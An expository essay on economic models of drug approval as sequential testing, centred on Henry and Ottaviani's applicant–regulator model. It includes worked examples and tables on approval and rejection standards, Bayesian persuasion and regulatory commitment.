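# Persuading a regulator through sequential testing before approval

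## The applicant, the regulator and the sequential test

Before a company may sell a new drug, it has to persuade a regulator that the drug is safe and effective, and it pays for the clinical trials that provide the evidence. The results come in stages, and after each stage the company can run another trial, apply for approval with the evidence it has, or drop the drug. Another trial may cost tens of millions of dollars and take years, and its results may be unfavorable. The regulator sees the results without paying for the trials, and it answers to the public if it approves a useless or harmful drug.

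Economists treat the approval process as a problem of sequential testing, in which someone decides after every result whether to continue. Here the applicant pays for the tests and chooses when to stop, while the regulator chooses how much evidence is enough. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, built the central model by taking the statistician Abraham Wald's 1940s theory of a single decision maker and dividing the decisions between two. Drug approval is their main case, but the model also fits a developer testing a new technology to win over a buyer, or a company division gathering evidence to persuade headquarters to launch a product.

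### How a drug comes before the regulator

In the United States, a company must file an Investigational New Drug application with the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before it tests a drug on people, according to FDA's public guide *Step 3*. The application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed studies and the results of any earlier research on humans. FDA then has 30 days either to let the trials begin or to impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops them. FDA put 8.9 percent of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013 on hold and eventually authorised half of the held applications, according to figures cited by Henry and Ottaviani.

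Trials on humans follow in phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, mostly to learn what dose the body tolerates, and about 70 percent of drugs move on to Phase 2. There, researchers give the drug to as many as several hundred patients for up to two years and look for side effects and early signs of benefit. About a third of drugs move on to Phase 3. Phase 3, or pivotal, trials enrol 300 to 3,000 patients and run for one to four years, and only 25 to 30 percent of drugs get past them. Multiplying these shares shows that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The company can end the trials at any time.

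By convention, a company needs two successful pivotal trials before it applies to market a drug, because an inert substance is much less likely to pass two trials by luck than one. The chance is 250 in 10,000 for a single trial and about 6 in 10,000 for two (0.025 times 0.025), according to Mondaq's legal note *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*, which also puts the cost of one pivotal trial at 30 to 150 million dollars. The convention has loosened, and *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. However, the FDA's revised draft guidance of 2026 does not explicitly make a single trial the default.

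### Wald's problem

An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of observations in advance, so the tester has to keep collecting data even when lopsided early results have made the answer fairly plain. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis ran into a decision problem of this sort during the Second World War, when they were analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how their problem led Wald to sequential analysis. Wald published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

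In Wald's problem, applied to approval, a single statistician both tests a product and decides whether to approve it. She does not know whether the product is good or bad, and her belief is the probability that it is good, given all results so far. She pays for each test, and she alone gains if she approves a good product and loses if she approves a bad one. At every moment she can test further, approve, or reject.

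In the solution, the regulator approves as soon as her belief reaches an upper level, the approval standard $S$, and rejects as soon as it falls to a lower level, the rejection standard $s$. In between she keeps testing. A test is worth paying for only if it might change her decision. At a belief of 0.99 hardly any single result would stop her from approving, and at 0.01 hardly any would stop her from rejecting, so she does better to save the money. In the middle, a few results could lead her to either decision.

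The standards do not change during testing. She cannot recover money already spent, and further tests cost the same and are as informative as they were at the start, so a belief of 0.5 after two years of testing calls for the same action as a belief of 0.5 on the first day. To find the standards, one works out the best $S$ for any given $s$ and the best $s$ for any given $S$. The online appendix to Henry and Ottaviani contains a proof that some pair always satisfies both conditions.

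She can still go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a bad product that she approves, and a false negative is a good product that she does not. Her standards fix how often each happens. Among products that reach $S = 0.9$, one in ten is bad, because that is what a belief of 0.9 means. Among those she drops at $s = 0.1$, one in ten was good. How many products end up in each group follows from a property of any belief that obeys the rules of probability: it cannot be expected to rise or to fall, since if she expected good news she should already have raised it. A starting belief $q_0$ must therefore equal the average of the two end points, weighted by the chance $p$ of ending at the upper one:

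$$q_0 = pS + (1-p)s, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{q_0 - s}{S - s}.$$

Starting from 0.3, with standards of 0.1 and 0.9, a product has one chance in four of approval.

### Adding up results in log odds

The same result moves a belief of 0.5 much more than a belief of 0.95. Log odds, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) for a belief p, are easier to update because each result changes them by an amount that depends only on the result.

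Suppose the belief that the product is good is 0.3. The odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 and the log odds are −0.847. A small test then comes back favourable. A good product produces a favourable result with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so the result is 1.5 times as likely if the product is good. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the log odds rise to −0.847 + 0.405 = −0.442. The odds are now 0.643, and the belief is 0.643/1.643 = 0.391. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without logarithms (0.18/0.46), but log odds make later updates simpler, because each favourable result adds 0.405 and each unfavourable one subtracts 0.405. The order of the results makes no difference. Three favourable results in total raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.591.

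A pivotal trial moves the belief much further. Suppose a good drug passes such a trial four times in five and an inert one passes 250 times in 10,000. A success is then 32 times as likely if the drug is good, so it adds 3.47 to the log odds and raises a belief of 0.3 to 0.93. A second success raises it to 0.998. If the first trial fails, the belief falls from 0.3 to 0.08.

Henry and Ottaviani make the tests infinitely small and let the results flow in continuously. The running total of results, $x$, drifts upward at rate $\mu$ if the product is good and downward at rate $-\mu$ if it is bad. On top of the drift there is random noise with variance $\rho^2$ per unit of time. After a time $t$ the total is therefore normally distributed around $\mu t$ or around $-\mu t$, with variance $\rho^2 t$ in both cases. The log of the ratio of the two densities is

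$$\frac{(x+\mu t)^2 - (x-\mu t)^2}{2\rho^2 t} = \frac{2\mu x}{\rho^2},$$

and this is what the evidence up to time $t$ adds to the log odds. Only the running total counts; how it got there is irrelevant.

The log odds are thus the starting log odds plus $x$ times the constant $2\mu/\rho^2$. Multiplying the drift of $x$ by that constant gives the drift of the log odds, $+m$ for a good product and $-m$ for a bad one, where

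$$m = \frac{2\mu^2}{\rho^2}.$$

Multiplying the variance by the square of the constant gives $4\mu^2/\rho^2$, which is $2m$, so $m$ alone describes the test. A higher $m$ means faster learning, either because good and bad products differ more or because the measurements are less noisy. Over a time $t$ the log odds move by $mt$ on average in the right direction, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mt}$. The standard deviation is larger than the average movement until $t = 2/m$, so early results are quite often misleading.

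### One decision, two parties

Henry and Ottaviani keep Wald's tests and divide the statistician's job. Their premises are these.

- The product is either good or bad, and the two parties start from the same belief about which it is.
- The applicant pays $c$ per unit of time for testing and gains $v$ from approval, whether or not the product is good.
- The regulator pays nothing for tests. Approving a good product brings it a gain, and approving a bad one brings it a loss.
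- Rejection is worth zero to both.
- Both see every result.
- The decision is final.

They also let both parties discount the future at a common rate, so that delay has a price of its own.

The applicant gains $v$ from approval whether or not the product is good, and most of the model's results follow from this assumption. Wald's statistician wants to know whether the product is good, but the applicant cares only insofar as the answer helps it get approval, and will pay for information only for that purpose. Henry and Ottaviani defend the flat gain on the grounds that drug makers are largely shielded from liability for harmful drugs unless they misrepresented the evidence. They add that the model can accommodate a gain that depends on quality, though this creates more cases to distinguish. Assuming that results are public is less restrictive than it looks, since the outcome is the same if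 the applicant sees the results in private, can prove what they are, and cannot hide how long it has been testing. If it can hide the length of testing, the outcome changes considerably. I think the crudest simplification is that a product can only be good or bad, which leaves no room for a drug that helps a little.

The regulator's side needs one more quantity. Suppose the regulator had to decide at once, with no further tests. At belief $q$, approval yields the gain with probability $q$ and the loss with probability $1-q$, so the regulator is indifferent when

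$$q \times \text{gain} = (1-q) \times \text{loss}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q = \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain} + \text{loss}}.$$

The break-even belief is the probability that a product is good at which the regulator gains as much from approving it as from rejecting it. Henry and Ottaviani call this the myopic cutoff. It depends only on the ratio of the harm from a bad approval to the benefit from a good one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the break-even belief is 0.9. A regulator with these payoffs would never approve below that level. Approval is better than rejection above it, but more testing may be better than either, particularly when somebody else pays for the tests.

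### The running example

Suppose the starting belief that a product is good is 0.3, and approval is worth $v = 1$ to the applicant. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 1.5 from approving a bad one, so its break-even belief is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Henry and Ottaviani use these regulator payoffs in several figures. Testing costs $c/m = 0.1$, which means the applicant spends a tenth of the value of approval in the time it takes the log odds to drift by one unit. There is no discounting.

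As a point of comparison, imagine that the regulator ran the tests and paid for them itself, which would make it Wald's statistician again. Let $V(q)$ be the value of being at belief $q$ with the option to go on testing. The belief fluctuates with variance $2mq^2(1-q)^2$ per unit of time, which is largest at 0.5 and vanishes near 0 and 1. While testing continues, what the regulator expects to gain from these fluctuations must just cover the cost:

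$$m\,q^2(1-q)^2\,V''(q) = c.$$

At each standard, the value of continuing must equal the value of stopping, and their slopes must match. So $V$ and its slope are both zero at $s$, and at $S$ they equal $2.5S - 1.5$ and 2.5, respectively. Solving these conditions numerically gives $s \approx 0.145$ and $S \approx 0.917$.

With a starting belief of 0.3, such a regulator would approve about 20 percent of products. It would approve 2.4 percent of the bad ones and reject 38 percent of the good ones, and that rejection rate is high because of the low starting belief and the cost of testing. Testing would last $0.8/m$ on average for a bad product and $1.6/m$ for a good one. A fixed-length test with the same two error rates would always have to run for about $2.6/m$, so the reduction in average testing time that Wald and Wolfowitz proved is large here.

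An applicant gains nothing by testing to raise the belief from 0.6 to 0.917. Its gain is 1 at any belief high enough for the regulator to approve, and each further test costs money and may produce an unfavourable result.

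## When the applicant stops testing

An applicant that knows the approval standard $S$ will therefore apply as soon as the belief reaches it. Deciding when to give up is harder, because after a run of poor results the applicant must weigh the chance of still reaching $S$ against the cost of further tests. The belief at which it gives up is its rejection standard $s$. Henry and Ottaviani define the applicant's best reply to a given $S$ as the $s$ that maximizes its expected payoff. For now the applicant takes $S$ as fixed, and how the regulator sets it is a separate question.

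In the running example, the approval standard is 0.9, the starting belief is 0.3 and approval is worth 1 to the applicant. If the applicant plans to drop the product when the belief falls to 0.2, it wins approval 14 percent of the time and spends an average of 0.063 on tests, so its expected payoff is 0.080. If it waits until the belief falls to 0.05, its chance of approval doubles to 29 percent, but its average spending more than triples to 0.205, and its expected payoff is 0.089. The best plan is to drop the product at about 0.107, which gives a 24 percent chance of approval and an expected payoff of 0.108.

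The applicant's best rejection standard $s$ does not depend on its starting belief. If the approval standard is 0.9, an applicant starting at 0.3 and another starting at 0.7 should both give up at 0.107. The choice of $s$ only matters once the belief has fallen that far, and by then the two are in the same position. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this also holds when the parties discount the future. In their equations, the current belief multiplies both the gain and the cost of lowering $s$ by the same factor, so it cancels. The applicant therefore never wants to revise its plan halfway through and needs no binding promise to carry it out. It also follows that a product whose starting belief is already below $s$ gets no tests.

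### Deriving the best reply

Without discounting, a single equation gives the best reply. Let $U(q)$ be the applicant's value of being at belief $q$ while testing continues. The belief fluctuates exactly as it did for Wald's statistician, so the same condition applies:

$$m\,q^2(1-q)^2\,U''(q) = c.$$

Write $L(q)$ for the log odds, and let $h(q) = (2q-1)L(q)$. Differentiating twice gives $h''(q) = \frac{1}{q^2(1-q)^2}$, so every solution has the form

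$$U(q) = \frac{c}{m}\,h(q) + A + Bq.$$

There are three unknowns, namely the constants $A$ and $B$ and the rejection standard $s$. Three conditions determine them.

- At $S$ the regulator approves, so $U(S) = v$.
- At $s$ the applicant drops the product, so $U(s) = 0$.
- At $s$ the value must also be flat, so $U'(s) = 0$. Economists call this smooth pasting.

The third condition holds because the slope of $U$ at $s$ can be neither positive nor negative. Suppose it were positive, and the applicant tested for a further short time $t$ instead of dropping the product at $s$. The belief would move up or down by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{t}$. If it moved down, the applicant would drop the product and lose only the cost of the test, $ct$. If it moved up, the applicant would gain an amount proportional to $\sqrt{t}$, which is far larger than $ct$ when $t$ is short. Testing on would therefore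 be better than stopping, so $s$ could not be the best place to stop. If the slope were negative, $U$ would be below zero just above $s$, and the applicant should have given up earlier.

No such condition applies at $S$, because the applicant, unlike Wald's statistician, does not choose $S$.

The two conditions at $s$ fix $A$ and $B$ and leave

$$U(q) = \frac{c}{m}\Big[h(q) - h(s) - h'(s)(q-s)\Big].$$

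Setting $U(S) = v$ and writing out $h$ and its slope gives the equation for the best reply:

$$(2S-1)\big[L(S)-L(s)\big] + \frac{(1-2s)(S-s)}{s(1-s)} = \frac{vm}{c}.$$

The expression on the left has a simple geometric meaning. It is the height of the curve $h$ at $S$ above the straight line that touches the curve at $s$. The curve bends upward everywhere, so this gap grows when $S$ moves up, and it shrinks when $s$ moves up towards $S$. The right-hand side is a constant. If the regulator raises $S$, the gap becomes too large, and only a higher $s$ can bring it back. In terms of derivatives,

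$$\frac{ds}{dS} = \frac{s^2(1-s)^2\,\big[h'(S)-h'(s)\big]}{S-s} > 0.$$

The first proposition in Henry and Ottaviani includes the same result with discounting. A stricter standard makes approval more distant and more expensive to reach, so the applicant abandons its product at a belief that would previously have led it to keep testing. The regulator gets more evidence about products that do well and less about products that start badly.

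The applicant's gain from approval, its cost of testing and the speed of learning enter the equation only through the ratio $vm/c$. Doubling the speed of learning therefore has the same effect on $s$ as halving the cost of testing or doubling the gain from approval. When tests are very cheap, $s$ is roughly $Sc/(vm)$, which goes to zero as the cost does.

### What a stricter standard does to testing

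In the running example, $vm/c$ is 10. The table gives the equation's solutions for five approval standards, starting from a belief of 0.3. The figures are original calculations, not taken from Henry and Ottaviani.

| Approval standard $S$ | Rejection standard $s$ | Chance of approval | Good products lost | Bad products approved | Average testing time (units of $1/m$) | Applicant's expected payoff |
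|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.055 | 45% | 10% | 26% | 1.09 | 0.340 |
| 0.9 | 0.107 | 24% | 27% | 3.5% | 1.35 | 0.108 |
| 0.95 | 0.126 | 21% | 33% | 1.5% | 1.36 | 0.075 |
| 0.99 | 0.167 | 16% | 47% | 0.2% | 1.28 | 0.033 |
| 0.999 | 0.249 | 7% | 78% | 0.01% | 0.64 | 0.003 |

The chance of approval $p$ is $(0.3-s)/(S-s)$, as before. The share of good products lost is $(1-p)s/0.3$, and the share of bad products approved is $p(1-S)/0.7$. On average, $h$ evaluated at the current belief rises by $m$ per unit of time, so the average testing time is $[p\,h(S)+(1-p)\,h(s)-h(0.3)]/m$.

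Out of a hundred products in this example, 30 are good and 70 are bad. At a standard of 0.6, the regulator approves 18 of the bad products and the applicant drops 3 of the good ones. At 0.9, the regulator approves between 2 and 3 bad products and the applicant drops 8 good ones. A standard of 0.999 prevents nearly all the remaining bad approvals, but the applicant drops 23 of the 30 good products. The regulator never sees enough evidence to judge these 23 because the applicant stopped testing them.

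The applicant gives up sooner as the standard rises. With the small tests from the earlier example, each of which moves the log odds by 0.405, it takes about five more unfavourable results than favourable ones to end the program at a standard of 0.6, and about three more at 0.9. At 0.999 a single unfavourable result is more than enough, while approval would require about nineteen more favourable results than unfavourable ones.

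Total spending on tests first rises with the standard and then falls. A stricter standard lengthens testing for products that keep doing well, but shortens it for the others because the applicant gives up on them sooner. The first effect is larger up to a standard of about 0.95. Beyond that the second is larger, and average testing falls by more than half between 0.95 and 0.999. At about 0.9996 the rejection standard reaches 0.3, the starting belief about the product, and the applicant does no testing, so the regulator learns nothing and approves nothing.

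These turning points depend on the product. If the standard stays at 0.9 but approval is worth twice as much to the applicant, so that $vm/c$ is 20, the applicant keeps testing until the probability that the product works falls to 0.051, and abandons only 12 percent of good products. If approval is worth half its original value, the applicant stops at 0.22, abandons 65 percent of good products, and does little more than a third of the original testing. A uniform standard is therefore hardest on products with small markets, such as drugs for rare diseases, even when they are just as likely to work.

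A uniform standard also discourages testing of products with low starting beliefs. A product with a starting belief of 0.1 gets tested if the standard is 0.6 but not if it is 0.9. In this example, no product with a starting belief below 0.055 gets tested, because the regulator would never approve at less than its break-even belief of 0.6. Henry and Ottaviani show that such a lower limit exists in general, and that no standard can induce testing below it.

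An applicant will sometimes keep testing at beliefs where someone who wants to know the truth would give up. In the earlier example, the regulator that paid for its own tests approved at a belief of 0.917 and rejected at 0.145. An applicant facing a standard of 0.917 would continue down to 0.112. Approval at 0.917 is worth 1 to the applicant but only 0.79 to the regulator, because some of the products it approves are bad.

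### When tests cost nothing

The applicant in the running example gives up only because testing is costly. Brocas and Carrillo had already worked out what happens when tests are free. Their paper *Influence through ignorance* (2007) studies how far one party can sway another simply by deciding when public information stops arriving, as when a committee chairman ends the discussion and calls a vote, or a newspaper brings its reporters home. It grew out of their working paper *A Theory of Influence* (2005), which sets out the model in full. Henry and Ottaviani describe one version of their own model as the continuous-time limit of Brocas and Carrillo's, with costs and discounting added.

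In the working paper, each test gives one of two results and is right with a probability $\theta$ above one half. Everyone sees the result. Brocas and Carrillo treat the number of favourable results minus the number of unfavourable ones as continuous, which is a good approximation when each test reveals little. Under that approximation, a higher $\theta$ makes the belief reach an upper or a lower level sooner, but does not change the probability that it reaches the upper one first.

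With free tests, an applicant that needs approval has no reason ever to drop a product. It stops at $S$ if the belief gets there, and otherwise it continues until everyone is practically certain that the product is bad. No good product is lost. The share of bad products that the regulator approves is

$$\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\times\frac{1-S}{S}.$$

Brocas and Carrillo give an example in which the regulator initially believes a product is good with probability 1/2 and approves it if that probability reaches 2/3. All of the good products and half of the bad ones are approved, so three quarters of products get through although only half are good. The regulator sees every result, knows what the applicant is doing and updates its belief correctly. The applicant still gets many bad products approved by stopping as soon as the evidence is just good enough. The regulator cannot infer anything from the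 decision to stop, because the applicant has no private information.

The press summary *Too much information?* (2008) gives the example of a drug company that must publish all its studies. If the early trials find no short-term side effects, the company may choose not to run follow-up trials before releasing the drug.

In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed what a persuader could achieve if it could design any test and commit in advance to revealing the outcome. Henry and Ottaviani show that, as the cost of testing and the discount rate go to zero, an applicant that can only choose when to stop does equally well. In the running example with a standard of 0.6, that upper limit is a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.340 when the applicant has to pay for its tests.

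An applicant may stop testing even when tests are free. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the decision maker has three options, and the leader who controls the information likes one of them best, another moderately and the last not at all. A drug company would be in this position if the regulator could also approve the drug for a narrower use. Suppose the regulator grants the narrower approval from a belief of 1/3 and full approval from 2/3. At a belief of 1/3, an applicant that keeps testing until it either gets full approval or fails completely has a chance of one half (1/3 divided by 2/3) of getting full approval. Further results could take the narrower approval away, so the applicant stops if that approval is worth more than half as much as the full one.

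Brocas and Carrillo also point out that the applicant's influence depends on the regulator having a threshold. Suppose a committee hired a candidate with a probability proportional to how good he seemed. The chairman could then gain nothing by choosing when to hold the vote, because more evidence would not change the committee's belief on average, and so would not change the average chance of a hire. Similarly, if a regulator approved a drug with a probability proportional to its belief that the drug is good, an applicant that pays for tests would have no reason to run any. The jump from rejection to approval at $S$ gives the applicant a reason to test, and a reason to stop once the belief reaches $S$.

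A regulator that can run its own tests has some protection. Brocas and Carrillo let the decision maker learn the truth at a cost, measured in units of the payoff from the middle option. Keep the thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3, with a correct choice between the two extreme options worth 1.5, and let the truth cost 0.2. At a belief of 2/3 the decision maker prefers to pay, because knowing the truth would raise her expected payoff from 1 to 1.5. She stops wanting to pay only when her belief reaches 0.87. The leader anticipates this and supplies free information up to that level, so she never has to pay. Starting from a belief of 1/2, the share of bad cases in which the leader gets his way falls from one half to about 15 percent. Competition between sources of information has a similar effect. USC, the authors' university, reported their finding that it can in some circumstances remove the leader's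 influence altogether.

### Do people stop where the theory predicts?

In *Information gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (2012) tested a related model in a laboratory. Two adversaries can spend resources on public information about an unknown state of the world, each hoping to influence a decision maker. The experimenters varied the adversaries' information costs over 40 matches. In theory, when one adversary's costs rise, that adversary should collect less evidence and the other should collect more.

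Henry and Ottaviani cite this experiment to support their claim that a higher $S$ leads to a higher $s$. The support is indirect, since nobody in the laboratory announces an approval standard. The point at which each adversary gives up is in effect the standard its opponent has to reach. If one side's costs rise, it gives up earlier, so its opponent has less far to go and should be more persistent, just as an applicant is when a regulator lowers its standard.

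The subjects mostly behaved this way. They collected more evidence when their own cost was low and when the other adversary's cost was high. Their choices departed from the theory in 15 percent of cases, and the errors leaned towards too much testing. *Information gatekeepers* reports a rate of 39 percent for over-sampling and 8 percent for under-sampling. These figures are consistent if subjects continued in 39 percent of the cases where they should have stopped, and stopped in 8 percent of the cases where they should have continued. If so, the theory called for stopping in a little under a quarter of the decisions.

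The main discrepancy was that sampling declined smoothly around the predicted stopping point, whereas in the theory it ends abruptly there. The smooth-pasting condition may explain this. Near $s$, the value of continuing is almost zero and almost flat, so running a test or two too many barely lowers a subject's expected payoff and gives them little sign of the mistake. This may also be why the subjects learned little over the 40 matches.

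The tendency to over-test also fits the running example. At a standard of 0.9, the applicant that keeps testing until 0.05 gives up 0.019 of its expected payoff, while the one that stops at 0.2 gives up 0.028, although 0.2 is slightly closer to the best point in log odds. If drug companies err in the same direction as the laboratory subjects, they drop fewer good products than the table implies. The applicant that keeps testing until 0.05 loses 12 percent of good products instead of 27 percent, and spends 50 percent more on tests.

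## How strict a standard the regulator sets

The approval standard a regulator would choose depends on the rules of the procedure, especially whether it can send an applicant back for more tests and whether it can commit in advance. Henry and Ottaviani compare three sets of rules, modeling each as a game with its own order of moves. In all three, the applicant decides when to give up, because nobody can force it to pay for tests. The rejection standard is therefore always the applicant's best response to the approval standard it expects, and the games differ in how the approval standard is set.

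### One application, one answer

Under one-shot application, the applicant chooses at every moment whether to run another test, apply, or drop the product. If it applies, the regulator must approve or reject the product, and either decision ends the game, so the regulator cannot ask for another trial and the applicant cannot run more tests and reapply.

A regulator in this position approves whenever the belief is at or above its break-even level. In the running example, the applicant therefore applies as soon as the belief reaches 0.6, and its best reply to that threshold is to drop the product if the belief first falls to 0.055. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome if the parties base their choices only on the current belief.

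The regulator gains nothing from the tests. Of a hundred products that start at a belief of 0.3, it approves 45, of which 27 are good and 18 are bad. It gains 27 from the good ones and loses 18 times 1.5, also 27, on the bad ones. It would have done as well by rejecting all hundred untested. This holds for any payoffs, because the applicant always stops testing at the belief where approval is worth zero to the regulator.

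A rule that allows only one application works in the applicant's favour, because the regulator knows that refusing will not produce the further trial it would like to see.

### How far persuasion can go

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses a prosecutor as its example of a persuader who is free to design the evidence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order), but must by law report the full outcome.

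An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent defendants. When it points to guilt, the judge's probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, just enough to convict, so she convicts 60 percent of the time. Convicting is still her best choice in those cases, even though she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

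Two features of this investigation carry over to other cases. First, when the judge convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could let the investigation point to guilt for a few more innocent defendants and she would still convict. Second, when she acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If she acquitted some guilty defendants, the prosecutor could win more convictions by having the investigation point to guilt for them too.

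To find the best evidence, Kamenica and Gentzkow use the fact that a persuader can produce any spread of final beliefs whose average is the starting belief. They plot the persuader's payoff against the belief, join two points on the graph with a straight line, and read the line's height at the starting belief. The line that is highest there gives the best evidence. In the running example, the applicant's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.6 and 1 for beliefs of 0.6 or more. The best line runs from the origin to the point (0.6, 1), and its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. So an applicant with free choice of evidence would obtain approval with probability 0.5. The regulator would approve every good product and two in seven of the bad ones.

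Henry and Ottaviani's applicant can only continue or stop a test of a fixed kind, yet under one-shot application its expected payoff converges to the ideal persuader's as the cost of testing and the discount rate go to zero. When the evidence is favorable, the applicant already stops where the ideal persuader would, at the break-even belief. When the evidence is unfavorable, it stops too early, but its rejection standard falls towards zero as the cost does. In the running example, without discounting, the applicant's expected payoff is 0.340 at the original cost, 0.472 when tests cost a tenth as much, and 0.496 when they cost a hundredth as much. The discount rate must also go to zero because otherwise a later approval is worth less than an immediate one, even when tests are free.

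The applicant reaches the ideal persuader's payoff without promising to follow its plan, since it never wants to revise it. The results don't have to be public either. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the persuader gathers information in private, discloses whichever verifiable findings it likes, and under general conditions still gets the same payoff. That model, however, lets the persuader design every experiment.

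Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) showed that the method of drawing lines still works when information costs money, as long as the cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty. Sequential testing meets this condition because average spending is $c/m$ times the average rise in $h$, the function from the applicant's best reply. If one subtracts $(c/m)\,h$ from the step and draws the best line again, the line starts from the edge of the step at $S$ and touches the curve at $s$ without crossing it, which is the smooth-pasting condition in geometric form.

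### When the regulator can always ask for more

The second game also lets the applicant resume testing, instead of dropping the product, if the regulator turns down an application. Neither side can commit in advance to what it will do. Henry and Ottaviani point out that the outcome is the same if the regulator chooses at each moment between approving and waiting, and the applicant then chooses between testing and giving up.

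An application at a belief of 0.6 now fails. The regulator gains nothing from approving at that belief, so it loses nothing by waiting, and the next results may show that the product is bad. It also knows that the applicant, being so close to approval, will resume testing rather than give up. It keeps refusing until the belief is so high that the loss from delaying a probably good product outweighs the value of further results.

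The regulator's approval standard depends on when the applicant gives up. The regulator's best reply to a rejection standard $s$, the belief at which the applicant abandons a product, is the approval standard that gives the regulator the highest expected payoff. This best reply falls as $s$ rises. When the applicant abandons products readily, further testing more often ends in the loss of a good product, so the regulator settles for less evidence. The applicant's best reply rises with the approval standard, so the two curves cross once below a belief of 1, and Henry and Ottaviani prove that this crossing is the only equilibrium outcome. (The curves also meet where both standards equal 1, but this is not an equilibrium because an applicant that applied just below 1 would be approved.) Both standards are higher than under one-shot application, so the regulator gets more evidence before approving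 a product, but the applicant also gives up sooner when results are bad.

The regulator must be at least slightly impatient for this game to have a sensible outcome. Without discounting, its expected payoff in the running example would be

$$\frac{0.3-s}{S-s}\,(2.5S-1.5).$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $S$ has the same sign as $1.5-2.5s$, which is positive whenever $s$ is below 0.6. The regulator would therefore want a higher standard however high the standard already was, because it loses nothing from testing or delay.

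The effect of the discount rate $r$ depends on the speed of learning $m$. When $r/m$ is 0.1, a payoff loses about a tenth of its value in the time the log odds take to drift by one unit. The table shows where the two best replies cross as discounting weakens. The figures are original calculations from the equations in Henry and Ottaviani's online appendix.

| $r/m$ | Approval standard $S$ | Rejection standard $s$ | Chance of approval from 0.3 |
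|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.944 | 0.148 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.183 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 0.9991 | 0.259 | 6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.395 | none |
| towards 0 | 0.99998 | 0.6 | none |

Once $r/m$ falls below about 0.0004, the rejection standard passes 0.3, and an applicant that starts at 0.3 runs no tests. In the limit, the applicant tests only products that the regulator would already be willing to approve. A perfectly patient regulator wants near-certainty, so it learns nothing about the products it is unsure of. This happens because the regulator is patient and the applicant pays for its tests. If tests were free, the applicant would never give up, and the same patience would lead to full information.

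The limit is far from any real procedure. Testing in the running example lasts about $1.35/m$ on average. If that average is four years, a discount rate of 3 percent a year makes $r/m$ roughly 0.09, close to its value in the first row.

A more serious doubt is that the applicant in this game can test, apply or give up, but cannot stop testing and wait. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), which presents a related model of persuasion over time, attributes the regulator's strong position to this restriction. If the applicant could stop at a belief of 0.7 and refuse to spend any more, the regulator would have to choose between approving now, which is worth 0.25 to it, and waiting for results that may never come. Real companies can suspend a program without abandoning it, so the crossing point probably overstates how much evidence a regulator without commitment can extract. The paper also notes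 that the one-shot outcome would break down if the regulator could decide at any time and waiting made it worse off. The regulator would expect no gain from the tests, so it would decide immediately.

### A promise made before testing starts

In the third game, the regulator announces a binding standard before the first test. The standard depends only on the belief, not on how long the testing took or the path of the results. The applicant then chooses when to give up, so the regulator in effect picks the point it prefers on the applicant's best-reply curve.

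Without discounting, the regulator's expected payoff in the running example is 0 at a standard of 0.6, 0.183 at 0.9, 0.185 at 0.95, 0.158 at 0.99 and 0.068 at 0.999. It peaks at about 0.186 with a standard of 0.934. At that standard, the applicant gives up when the probability that the product is good falls to 0.118. The regulator approves 22 percent of all products, but misses 31 percent of the good ones and approves 2 percent of the bad ones. The payoff changes little near its peak, so a regulator that promises 0.9 or 0.95 instead loses very little, whereas one that promises 0.999 loses more than half of the maximum payoff.

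To compare all three games, the regulator has to discount the future. With $r/m = 0.1$, the outcomes are these.

| | One-shot application | Commitment | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval standard $S$ | 0.6 | 0.886 | 0.944 |
| Rejection standard $s$ | 0.059 | 0.118 | 0.148 |
| Chance of approval | 44% | 24% | 19% |
| Good products lost | 11% | 30% | 40% |
| Bad products approved | 25% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
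| Regulator's expected payoff | 0 | 0.140 | 0.129 |
| Applicant's expected payoff | 0.313 | 0.087 | 0.049 |

A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance chooses a more lenient one. Without a promise it would insist on 0.944, but it does better by promising to accept 0.886. Suppose it lowers the standard from 0.944 to 0.92. If the applicant still gave up at 0.148, the regulator's payoff would fall by only 0.001, because 0.944 was its best reply to 0.148 and the payoff changes little near its maximum. But the applicant responds to the easier standard by testing down to 0.133, which raises the regulator's payoff by 0.009.

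Henry and Ottaviani prove the general result with the same comparison. The loss from approving a little too early is of second order, shrinking with the square of the concession, while the gain from the extra testing is of first order, shrinking only in proportion to it. The gain is this large because the applicant gives up far too soon from the regulator's point of view. The regulator pays for none of the tests and would like them to continue until the belief was practically zero. A small enough concession therefore always benefits the regulator. Each further concession helps less, and the best promise is the one at which the loss from conceding more would equal the gain. The applicant also benefits, since it faces a lower standard.

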